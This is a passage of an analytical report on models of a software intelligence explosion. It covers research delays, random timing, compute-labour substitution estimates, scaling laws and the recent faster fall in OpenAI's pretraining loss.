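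A floor rules out a singularity for any f, but growth at the floor is exponential only if each trip multiplies A by the same factor. Ord finds this assumption plausible but allows for others. If each trip adds a fixed amount, growth at the floor is linear. If the factor keeps rising with A, growth continues to outpace every exponential.

### A fixed delay and the case against one

Li and colleagues keep the power law and add a delay instead of steps. An improvement takes a time D to reach the AI workforce, so research labour depends on the software of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the latest software:

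dA/dt = c A(t)^(1−β) × (k A(t−D))^λ

Li and colleagues prove that, whatever the returns ratio r, there is no singularity if new software takes a fixed delay of D months, with D above zero, to start supplying labour. In the first D months, all the labour comes from software that existed before the start, so the amount of labour is finite. Because ideas get harder to find, finite labour cannot push the software level A to infinity in that time. The labour for the next D months comes from the software of the first D months, which is also finite, and the same argument applies to every later period.

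Growth is still extreme. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A is eventually multiplied by r every D months. With r = 1.39 and a three-month delay, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software a thousand times better than at the start becomes a million times better in about six months and a trillion times better in another six. This is far faster than the exponential phase Ord expects, because the model keeps a returns ratio above 1 at every level.

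The proof does not cover a system in which some improvements feed back instantly. Forethought gives examples that come close, such as better prompts, better tool use and more efficient inference, none of which needs a new training run. But even these take time to put in place, and a one-second delay is enough to remove the singularity from the equation. It is more useful to ask how long the delays are and whether they shrink.

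Forethought argues that training runs can become much shorter. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a more capable model in the same time or an equally capable one in half the time, provided that more chips can work on it in parallel. Suppose that without retraining, software has to double five times for the pace of progress to double. Halving the training time as well takes one more doubling, so the acceleration takes about 20% longer. The effect is larger in a toy model where training runs still take 100 days when AI takes over all the research. For one typical set of parameters, the time to infinity rises from about 5 months to 16.

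Both calculations let training time fall without limit, so they cannot show whether a singularity could still happen if training time had a minimum. Ord mentions similar work on shrinking training runs and expects training time to stop falling at some finite limit. Forethought also expects real AI to hit some limit before infinity. A minimum training time can rule out a singularity even if retraining does not stop progress from accelerating. Neither source has evidence on how short training runs could become.

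### Random timing

Improvements in AI arrive irregularly as well as late. In the main model of Li and colleagues, each improvement multiplies A by some factor, and the wait for the next one is random but gets shorter on average as A rises. If the exponent is 1.39 and each improvement doubles A, the average waits match the doubling times in the earlier worked example. The first is 4.5 months, and together they add up to 19.0 months.

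This model moves in steps and can still have a singularity, because the waits between steps can become arbitrarily short. Li and colleagues prove that randomness does not change the threshold. A singularity is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, for any distribution of improvement sizes, as long as the sizes are positive and independent of one another. Randomness affects only the date, and the size of that effect depends on whether progress comes in many small improvements or a few large ones.

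| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity | 5% to 95% range | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

Short and long waits average out when improvements are small, but when improvements are large, the first few waits make up much of the total, so a single long wait can delay the whole process. Li and colleagues concede that nothing measurable corresponds directly to the size of one improvement, so nobody can say which row is closest to reality.

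Uncertainty about r matters more than random timing for very late dates. Li and colleagues also run their model without randomness, drawing r from a distribution that matches Ho and Whitfill's interval for computer vision. Among the draws with r above 1, the median time to infinity is 17.3 months, but 15% take more than five years.

The forecast's relative precision stays the same as the singularity approaches. If improvements double A and the parameters are known, the 5% to 95% range for the remaining time is always 2.1 to 7.1 times the current expected doubling time. A government that needs twelve months to prepare a response and wants a 95% chance of finishing in time would therefore have to begin while the expected doubling time was at least 5.6 months. The example starts at 4.5 months, so the government would already be too late to have that chance, even if it detected the acceleration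 immediately.

### When a continuous model is good enough

As with ceilings, a continuous model can be wrong about growth reaching infinity and still be right about most of the growth before that. Ord gives the example of a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker 30 metres away. The volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, which are short enough that a continuous model works well for most purposes.

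Whether AI research is similar depends on the length of its steps. Take the 1.39 power curve, which starts at a growth rate of 0.154 a month, and let each step of T months add what the AI at its start would achieve at a constant speed:

A(n+1) = A(n) + 0.154 × T × A(n)^1.39

| Step length | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (continuous) | 15.5 months | 16.6 months | 16.7 months |
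| 1 day | 15.7 months | 16.9 months | Never |
| 1 month | 20 months | 24 months | Never |
| 3 months | 27 months | 36 months | Never |

With steps of a day, the continuous model is good enough. The singularity disappears, but a thousandfold gain comes only about five days later than the continuous model predicts. With steps of three months, it comes nearly twelve months later. Part of that delay is due to the calibration, because gains no longer compound within a step, and even the first doubling takes six months instead of 3.9. But the main problem is that once software is 2.8 times better than at the start, the continuous model has it doubling every three months, and after that faster than anyone could train a new model. If training runs stay near their 2025 length, the continuous model predicts even the first tenfold gain poorly. If they shorten as quickly as progress accelerates, it may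 hold for much longer. Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, which would help show whether training runs are shortening that quickly.

Whether growth has a singularity can also be a poor guide to its speed. If both loops in Ord's examples above start at A = 1, then after about 2.1 units of time the loop without a singularity has passed 10^600, while the loop with one has reached about 3.

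Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, simulate full automation of software research with 5% automation in other sectors, and obtain a singularity within six years. If every feedback loop took some minimum time, there would be no singularity, but growth over those six years could still be very fast. Solomonoff thought such infinities meant the equations had broken down, but he still expected the scientific community, human and artificial, to grow at least a hundredfold in the eleven years before the predicted singularity. He compared the effect to a century of inventions arriving in one year.

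AI progress can be dangerously fast without accelerating. Ord points out that if AI made research a constant ten times faster, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance. Davidson and Houlden estimate a 60% chance that a software explosion compresses more than three years of AI progress into one.

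## How the formula for combining compute and labour changes the answer

The equations so far include research labour but leave out experiments. Better software lets a fixed stock of chips run more AI researchers, but each of them may not have enough compute to test ideas. How much that shortage would slow progress depends on the formula used to combine labour with experiment compute.

### A ceiling on what labour can add

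Economists often combine two inputs with the *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) formula. For experiment compute K and research labour L, research output is

F = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

If K and L both equal 1 today, F does too. The weight a is the percentage by which research output would rise today if compute rose by 1%, and 1 − a is the corresponding figure for labour. ρ determines how well one input can replace the other. Economists usually quote the *elasticity of substitution*, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and each limits how much the other can raise output. At σ = 1, where ρ is zero, the formula becomes the *Cobb-Douglas* function, K^a × L^(1−a), which is a power law in each input.

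If compute stays fixed while labour grows and ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero and output approaches a ceiling of a^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses equal weights and ρ = −0.2, which gives a ceiling of 0.5^(−5) = 32. Even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make research only 32 times as fast. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal weights, output rises with the square root of labour and has no ceiling.

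| Increase in labour | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1) | ρ = 0.2 (σ = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.43 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10.4 | 32 | 96 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 | 5,033 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling | No ceiling |

The highest and lowest outputs differ by less than 4% after labour doubles, but by a factor of about 900 after it increases 100,000-fold.

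### When the ceiling prevents an explosion

Whitfill and Wu put F in the place of labour in Jones's equation:

dA/dt = δF^λ A^(1−β)

Experiment compute stays fixed, and AI labour grows in proportion to software quality A. Whether A grows explosively then depends on σ:

- If σ is below 1, F has a ceiling, so growth is explosive only if β is negative. Ideas would have to get easier to find as software improves.
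- If σ is exactly 1, growth is explosive if (1 − a)λ is greater than β. The returns ratio r = λ/β must exceed 1/(1 − a).
- If σ is above 1, growth is explosive if λ is greater than β, which is the familiar condition that r exceeds 1.

Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible because a constant number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without help from AI. So a σ below 1 effectively rules out an explosion in their model.

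With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill give compute, the Cobb-Douglas condition requires r to exceed 3 instead of the usual 1, and their central estimates are all well below that.

To compare the formulas over time, suppose λ = 1, β = 1/3, the returns ratio is a high 3, and compute and labour have equal weights. Suppose also that AI does all the research and software initially grows at 0.154 a month, as in the earlier examples. Under Cobb-Douglas, the first doubling takes 4.2 months and A reaches infinity after 39 months. With ρ = −0.2, the first doubling takes only half a day longer. But the growth rate peaks at 1.33 times its initial value, when software is 32 times better than at the start, and then falls. A thousandfold gain takes 37 months instead of 27, and a millionfold gain takes 129 months instead of 35.

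The ceiling can still be very high if σ is only slightly below 1. At σ = 0.99 and equal weights, research could become about 6 × 10²⁹ times as fast. So the formal result that there is no explosion is of little use to a forecaster unless σ is well below 1.

### Estimates from four AI labs

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the compute and staff that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek used between 2014 and 2024. They assume that each lab chose the cheapest mix of the two that would produce its research. For a CES formula, this implies

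ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/q) + a constant

where H is the number of staff, w is the average wage and q is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, the lab increases its compute per employee by σ percent. The estimate of σ is therefore the slope of a regression line. Whitfill and Wu allow each firm its own constant, to remove lasting differences in productivity, and assume that AI did no research work before 2025.

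The second version assumes that research on larger models needs larger experiments. It replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments that a lab can run. That number is the lab's research compute divided by the compute it uses for frontier training, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. If a model at a thousandth of frontier scale is informative enough, the factor is 1,000. Its size does not affect the estimate as long as it stays constant. The change adds a term for training compute to the regression.

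The data come from many places:

- Headcounts come from PitchBook, a business database, and include operations and product staff.
- Training compute is the yearly total for each lab's models in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. If a lab released no major model in a year, Whitfill and Wu carry over the previous year's figure.
- Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018. Whitfill and Wu fill the gaps with job postings and salary websites, and assume that salary makes up 40% of total pay.
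- The price of compute is the rental price of the chips that each lab was probably using, adjusted for their speed.

The main regressions use 27 firm-years, although the years Whitfill and Wu list for the four labs add up to only 25. With raw compute as the input, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. With near-frontier experiments as the input, σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu's simulated standard errors, 0.66 and 0.42, are larger than those in the table, but even with these, both main estimates are more than two standard errors from 1. The same data therefore support an explosion when the input is raw compute and rule it out when the input is near-frontier experiments.

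| Sample or method | σ with raw compute (standard error) | σ with near-frontier experiments (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimates | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

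Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar in every test, which is true of the experiments version but less so of the raw compute version. With raw compute, calculating compute prices differently lowers σ to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but not statistically distinguishable from it. The estimate from 2020 onwards is not clearly above 1 either.

### Why the two versions disagree

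Over the period, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs spent a growing share of their combined compute and labour budget on it. Buyers do this when two inputs are substitutes. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the cost of an experiment at a given fraction of frontier scale rose faster than wages. If the price of compute is measured by the cost of such an experiment, labs spent a larger share on compute as it became more expensive, which is the pattern expected of complements.

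The figure for research compute is the weakest part of the data. The news site The Information reported that in 2024 OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute. Whitfill and Wu apply this ratio to all four labs in every year, and call research compute their coarsest variable. If the true ratio changed a lot, both estimates could be wrong.

The problem is more serious in the experiments version. If research compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression, which unsurprisingly explains 98% of the variation. σ can then measure only how headcount responds to relative prices at a given level of training compute. The estimate of −0.10 means that labs employed about as many people when labour was expensive relative to compute as when it was cheap. This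 is weak evidence about how research works, because the labs were growing fast and their headcounts include sales staff.

Whitfill and Wu give one reason to doubt the raw-compute version. If it were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not change σ, yet σ falls from 2.58 to about zero. This test is weaker than it looks, because the fixed ratio makes training compute part of the regression's dependent variable. Both versions also rely on a small sample of four firms, get most of their variation from labs scaling up training over time, and treat all researchers as equally able. The study is much better evidence that the choice of input matters than for either value of σ.

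### Whether CES can be extrapolated

Sceptics of a software explosion at first took their estimates of σ from other industries. Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing (a ρ of about −0.4) and argued that complementarity this strong would end an explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights on compute and labour, these values give a maximum speed-up of between about 2 and 100 times.

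Forethought doubts that these numbers apply to AI research. The estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas an explosion would multiply labour by several orders of magnitude. Forethought calls this extrapolation "truly heroic", and the table of outputs above supports the criticism. When labour doubles, output is 1.38 with the manufacturing value and 1.41 with Cobb-Douglas, a difference that a small measurement error could hide. But as labour grows without limit, output with the manufacturing value never exceeds about six, while Cobb-Douglas output has no ceiling.

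Substitution also tends to be easier in the long run, because firms find ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Forethought suggests that AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks instead of decades. They might run smaller experiments, stop failing ones early or improve the software around a model. A compute shortage would have to block all of these routes to stop progress. Data on ordinary workers also measure the effect of hiring more people, not of making them smarter or faster thinkers. In a survey that Forethought cites, the median guess among eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

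These are good reasons to distrust a σ taken from factories, but they do not provide a better estimate. Forethought bases its own estimate on a judgement about the maximum speed. It finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, and concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. The forecast therefore depends on a guess about unlimited labour, the case furthest from any data, and CES only converts that guess into a parameter. Forethought accepts that a sceptic could defend a low maximum speed.

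Forethought expects a ρ in this range to matter little early in an explosion, when AI labour is 10 to 1,000 times the human contribution. That seems to understate the effect at the upper end, since a thousandfold increase in labour raises output to 10 times its starting level at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times under Cobb-Douglas. Overall, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

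### Which input is scarce at the start

The ceiling depends on compute's weight, a, as well as on ρ. At ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 if compute and labour have equal weights, 7.6 if compute's weight is two thirds, and 243 if it is one third. A maximum speed-up of 32 therefore depends partly on an assumption about which input is scarcer today.

Critics of the bottleneck argument object that equal weights can be right for only one ratio of labour to compute, and that there is no reason it should be today's ratio. For a company with today's chips and a single researcher, the same formula and weights would imply that no amount of hiring could make it more than 32 times as fast, which is absurd.

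The reply is that equal weights would be wrong for that company. One person could not use all those chips, so extra compute would be almost worthless and its weight would be close to zero. Real labs pay very high salaries for good researchers, who keep asking for more compute, so both inputs seem valuable today. This answers the objection for the starting point, although it supports equal weights only roughly.

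The formula is harder to reconcile with the history of the field. Compute for experiments has grown far more than the number of researchers. Suppose that compute per researcher has risen ten-thousandfold since the early 2010s, that ρ is −0.4, and that a 1% increase in either input now helps equally. In the early 2010s, a 1% increase in compute would then have helped about 40 times as much as a 1% increase in labour. Extra researchers would have been close to useless, which is hard to believe. At ρ = −0.2 the ratio is about 6, which is easier to accept.

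A defender of CES can avoid this problem by counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, because their number has not grown by orders of magnitude. Forethought responds that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years without slowing algorithmic progress. But the world total can fall while the leading labs, whose budgets have grown enormously, run as many as before. The historical argument is therefore strong evidence against a strongly negative ρ for raw compute, but only weak evidence against the idea that a shortage of near-frontier experiments would slow progress.

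### Whether better software makes experiments cheaper

In Whitfill and Wu's model, better software increases the supply of AI labour but not the supply of experiments. Forethought points out that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of the same ability. Both inputs then rise in proportion to A. Doubling both inputs in a CES formula doubles the output for any σ, so F also rises in proportion to A. The condition for an explosion is again that λ exceeds β, regardless of σ.

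It would also make the estimate of 2.58 from the AI labs too high, because the price of useful compute would have fallen faster than chip prices. The corrected value would lie between 1 and 2.58 if software efficiency rose along with the price of labour relative to compute.

This escape does not work if experiments have to use models near the frontier. As Chan and colleagues note, more efficient algorithms improve research and training in the same proportion. A lab that uses the gain to train a more capable model also needs more capable models in its experiments, so the number of near-frontier experiments stays the same. The lab could instead keep its models' ability fixed for a while and train them with less and less compute, which would give it more AI researchers of the same ability.

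Much of the dispute therefore depends on how well small experiments predict results at large scale. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve the method. But some of the most valuable ideas show little benefit in small models. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains only when training compute is high. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that a handful of such ideas may account for much of the measured gain in efficiency, and that earlier analyses of a software explosion ignored the compute bottleneck these ideas create.

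One study tried to measure how much efficiency gains depend on scale by retraining older designs with and without particular innovations. According to Tadepalli, the study accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of 2,700 came from changes that help more at larger scale, and the remaining factor of about 2.6 did not depend on scale. If this is typical, a lab with fixed compute might struggle even to recognise its best ideas. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed, which is fair, since nobody has measured how much more compute experiments need as frontier models grow.

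### A ceiling that rises as AI takes over tasks

The weights in Whitfill and Wu's formula never change. Tadepalli's model from October 2026 lets them shift. It divides AI research into many tasks, some of which AI can do and some of which only humans can do. The tasks are complements, with a σ of 0.61 in the main calibration. If u is the share of human-only tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most

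u^(−1/(1−σ))

times what the human researchers would produce alone. With σ at 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 when half the tasks are human-only, about 370 when a tenth are and about 134,000 when a hundredth are. An explosion is therefore possible even though σ is well below 1, because better AI keeps raising the ceiling.

Tadepalli assumes that a 1% rise in the level of AI technology makes compute η% more productive on the tasks AI can do and shrinks the human-only share by μ%. An explosion requires both of the following:

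- Efficiency returns, λη/β, are above 1.
- Capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), are above 1.

If only the efficiency condition holds, AI labour becomes abundant, but the tasks only humans can do still limit research. If only the capability condition holds, AI can do more kinds of task, but a fixed amount of compute has to cover all of them and the AI workforce grows too slowly. Whichever improves more slowly, efficiency or capability, eventually determines the pace of progress.

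The efficiency returns are the 1.07 mentioned earlier. Tadepalli estimates capability returns from the *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The evaluation organisation METR found that the time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human-only work. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with a 95% interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Efficiency returns are lower than capability returns in 80% of the simulated draws.

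Substitution between tasks matters little here. Learning σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Tadepalli draws σ from values between 0 and 0.83. With values above 1, the capability condition would drop out, and the share of draws with an explosion would rise only from 49% to 56%, the share in which the efficiency condition holds.

The result depends much more on the formula for the human-only share. That share falls as a power of technology, so it approaches zero but never reaches it. If 5% of the tasks always needed humans, the ceiling would stop rising at about 2,200 times human research output, and there would be no explosion, whatever the efficiency returns. The 60% figure comes from the lengths of 96 test tasks, which are weak evidence about whether some tasks will always need humans.

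The model also can't be used to answer Whitfill and Wu's question, because it leaves out experiment compute. AI can relieve a shortage of human labour by learning to do what humans do, but that would not relieve a shortage of chips for experiments.

### Measuring the bottleneck directly

Cunningham and colleagues ask how much an improvement in AI speeds up the next one, and allow this effect to shrink if labour, data or any type of compute becomes scarce. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. They calculate that progress accelerates without further growth in compute or staff if one more point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, and this figure has been rising. This approach can show whether acceleration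 has begun, but not how long it would last.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets. Such a trial could imitate an abundance of labour, because under CES with constant returns, how productive each input is depends only on the ratio between them. A team with a hundredth of its usual compute has the same ratio of compute to labour as a lab with a hundred times its usual staff. With equal weights, the team's output would fall to about 4% of normal if ρ is −0.4, 10% under Cobb-Douglas and 17% if ρ is 0.2. Those differences are large enough to measure, unlike those from doubling labour. The trial would test only human researchers, though, and AI researchers with better judgement might get more out of the same small budget.

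## Extrapolating the gains from training compute

Training runs also have a returns curve, and researchers have measured it over many orders of magnitude of compute. Developers first *pretrain* a language model by having it predict the next token in a vast body of text. They then test it on text it has not seen and calculate its *loss* (also called log-perplexity), the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. A lower loss means better predictions. A loss of 0.99 in natural-logarithm units means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) says that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

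A *scaling law* is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute C. It is usually a power law plus a floor:

loss = floor + a × C^(−b)

The floor is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because some of what people write is unpredictable. The other term is the avoidable loss, which shrinks by the same percentage with every tenfold rise in compute. OpenAI researchers published fits without a floor in 2020, and DeepMind's Chinchilla study added one in 2022. The numbers in both are now mainly of historical interest, since a and b depend on the algorithms and data of the time.

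### Curves that agree until the data run out

Suppose loss falls from 1.00 to 0.90 as compute rises a hundredfold, and nobody has yet trained a model with more compute. The table compares five curves that fit those two points. The last two follow the first curve up to the hundredfold point and then bend.

| Curve | Loss at 10 times the compute | At 100 times | At 10,000 times | At 1,000,000 times | Compute needed for a loss of 0.75 |
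|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 290,000 times |
| Floor of 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.756 | 1.6 million times |
| Floor of 0.7 | 0.945 | 0.900 | 0.833 | 0.789 | 690 million times |
| No floor, b halves after 100 times | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.854 | 0.810 | 840 million times |
| No floor, b doubles after 100 times | 0.949 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 5,400 times |

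At ten times the compute, the losses differ by less than 0.004, but the compute needed to reach a loss of 0.75 differs by a factor of more than 150,000. More precise measurements would help tell the floors apart, but no measurement below 100 times the compute could reveal either bend.

OpenAI does not know the floor on loss for its own data. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of loss as a measure. It adds that as models approach the floor, loss will fall more slowly, but each small drop will mean a larger increase in intelligence.

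A takeoff forecast therefore needs a second curve, relating loss to ability, and less is known about its shape. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76, and Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that such abilities would appear at that loss.

Models can also become more capable with almost no change in loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, compares losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a loss of about 0.904 and scored 127, while o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either, 0.876, but scored only 137. Much of the difference comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, which can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss.

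### Time horizons if compute slows down

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, avoid the two-step problem by relating compute directly to the time horizon, Y. They start from two equations:

Y = F(AC)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) K^λ

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms and K is experiment compute. The second equation is Jones's, with experiment compute replacing research labour. AI workers therefore cannot speed up research in this model, and Whitfill and colleagues say that it rules out an explosion through software alone. Their forecasts apply only if compute is the bottleneck, or until such an explosion begins.

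If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, algorithmic efficiency settles at λ/β times that rate. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiment compute grow together, which gives

growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. From 2019 to 2025 the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model that is possible only if ε was constant, which makes F a power law. If compute growth then halves, so does the growth of the time horizon. Adding human researchers whose numbers keep growing changes this only a little, to a drop of about 45%.

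To check that ε is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared the time horizons of models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family uses nearly the same algorithms, so the comparison isolates compute. Most of these time horizons are estimates from other benchmarks. After an adjustment for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data, a single slope explains 94.9% of the remaining variation in 30 data points, over about four orders of magnitude of compute. The slope is 0.454, so ten times the training compute gives a time horizon 2.8 times as long.

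For future compute, the forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, as reported in the press, and then holds growth at its 2029–2030 rate. Compute growth stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then slows. AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that completes them 80% of the time arrives seven years later than the simple trend implies. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the wait falls after the slowdown. If growth halves on some date, a milestone that was one year away is delayed by one year, and a milestone that was five years away is delayed by five.

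The data points level off somewhat at the top, however, so Whitfill and colleagues also fit a concave curve:

ln Y = constant + b × (C^ρ − 1)/ρ

The elasticity is now bC^ρ, which is constant if ρ is zero and falls as compute grows if ρ is negative. Whitfill and colleagues find that ρ is negative. Their curve explains 97.2% of the variation, compared with 94.9% for constant elasticity. They then recalibrate λ/β so that the new version also matches the record from 2018 to 2025. The slowdown delays the point at which AI can do one-week tasks at 50% reliability by two years with constant elasticity and by seven with the concave curve. They conclude that their main delay estimates are lower bounds if returns are concave at all, and upper bounds if returns are increasing.

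A slightly better fit thus adds five years to the delay, and little data supports either version. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the two families decisive evidence. If ρ is negative, the concave formula also puts a ceiling on the time horizon that the data do not show, because C^ρ shrinks towards zero as compute grows and ln Y can never rise above a fixed level. Other concave curves have no ceiling. For example, if the elasticity fell in proportion to 1/ln C, returns would keep worsening but the time horizon would still grow without limit. The levelling-off in the data is therefore a reason to expect a longer delay than the power law gives, but it only weakly supports a delay of seven years in particular.

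### The faster fall in loss since early 2026

OpenAI's record provides test data that earlier forecasters did not have. If compute grows by the same percentage every year, a power law with a floor predicts that loss will fall by less each year. For example, on the curve with a floor of 0.5 in the table above, increasing compute tenfold each year lowers the loss by 0.053 in the first year, then by 0.047, 0.042 and 0.038 in the next three.

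OpenAI's losses, by contrast, began to fall faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a breakpoint in February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast.

If the scaling curve hasn't changed, a fall seven times as fast requires at least seven times as many doublings of effective compute each year. If effective compute had been quadrupling every year, it would now have to grow about 16,000-fold a year. A jump of that size after steady growth is hard to believe, so either growth before 2026 was unusually slow or the measurements are misleading.

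The slow line averages a steep drop and a long plateau. Loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, which OpenAI released within about a year of each other. That drop is larger than the slow line predicts for three years. Loss then hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, although the larger GPT-4.5 did better. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the model at 0.76 in 2026, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.06 a year, and the recent rate is under three times that. Progress has sped up on either comparison, but the plateau accounts for much of the factor of seven.

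Changes in measurement could account for part of the contrast between the two periods. According to thezvi, Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each is harder to predict, and an uncorrected graph would understate early progress. That could exaggerate the contrast, but it could not cause a steep fall that began well after the change.

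A shift in training data towards code is harder to dismiss. OpenAI measures loss on its own codebase, so a model trained on more code could improve more on this test than at other things. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base reached a loss of 0.819 on the same test with the same tokenizer, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This makes it less likely that something specific to OpenAI's training explains the low losses, but both companies may have increased the share of code in their training data.

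### Whether the curve bent or moved

Two changes could make loss fall faster than an old scaling law predicts. The law could have had the wrong shape, so that returns to compute at large scale are better than the formula implied, as in the last row of the table. Or the curve could have moved because better algorithms and data lowered the loss at every level of compute. A simple way to write such a move is

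loss = floor + a × (AC)^(−b)

where A is again algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI's graph plots loss against the date, not against compute. A rise in A and a rise in C lower the loss in exactly the same way in this formula, so the graph cannot separate them. Nor can it show whether b has changed.

Other evidence suggests that OpenAI's training compute grew unevenly. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports Epoch AI's estimate that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. One Epoch AI analyst estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and such a run would have occupied about half of them for three months. Researchers had meanwhile found ways to get more ability from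 the same compute. Epoch AI's researchers expected pretraining compute to start growing again with GPT-6. If compute stops growing and then catches up, a graph of ability against time will have a kink even if ability rises smoothly with compute.

The gains from research can also arrive all at once, because a better method lowers the loss only when someone trains a new model with it. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems with pretraining, applied the backlog of human research and then used the compute it had accumulated in the meantime. gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, and the timing fits. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute,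 and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

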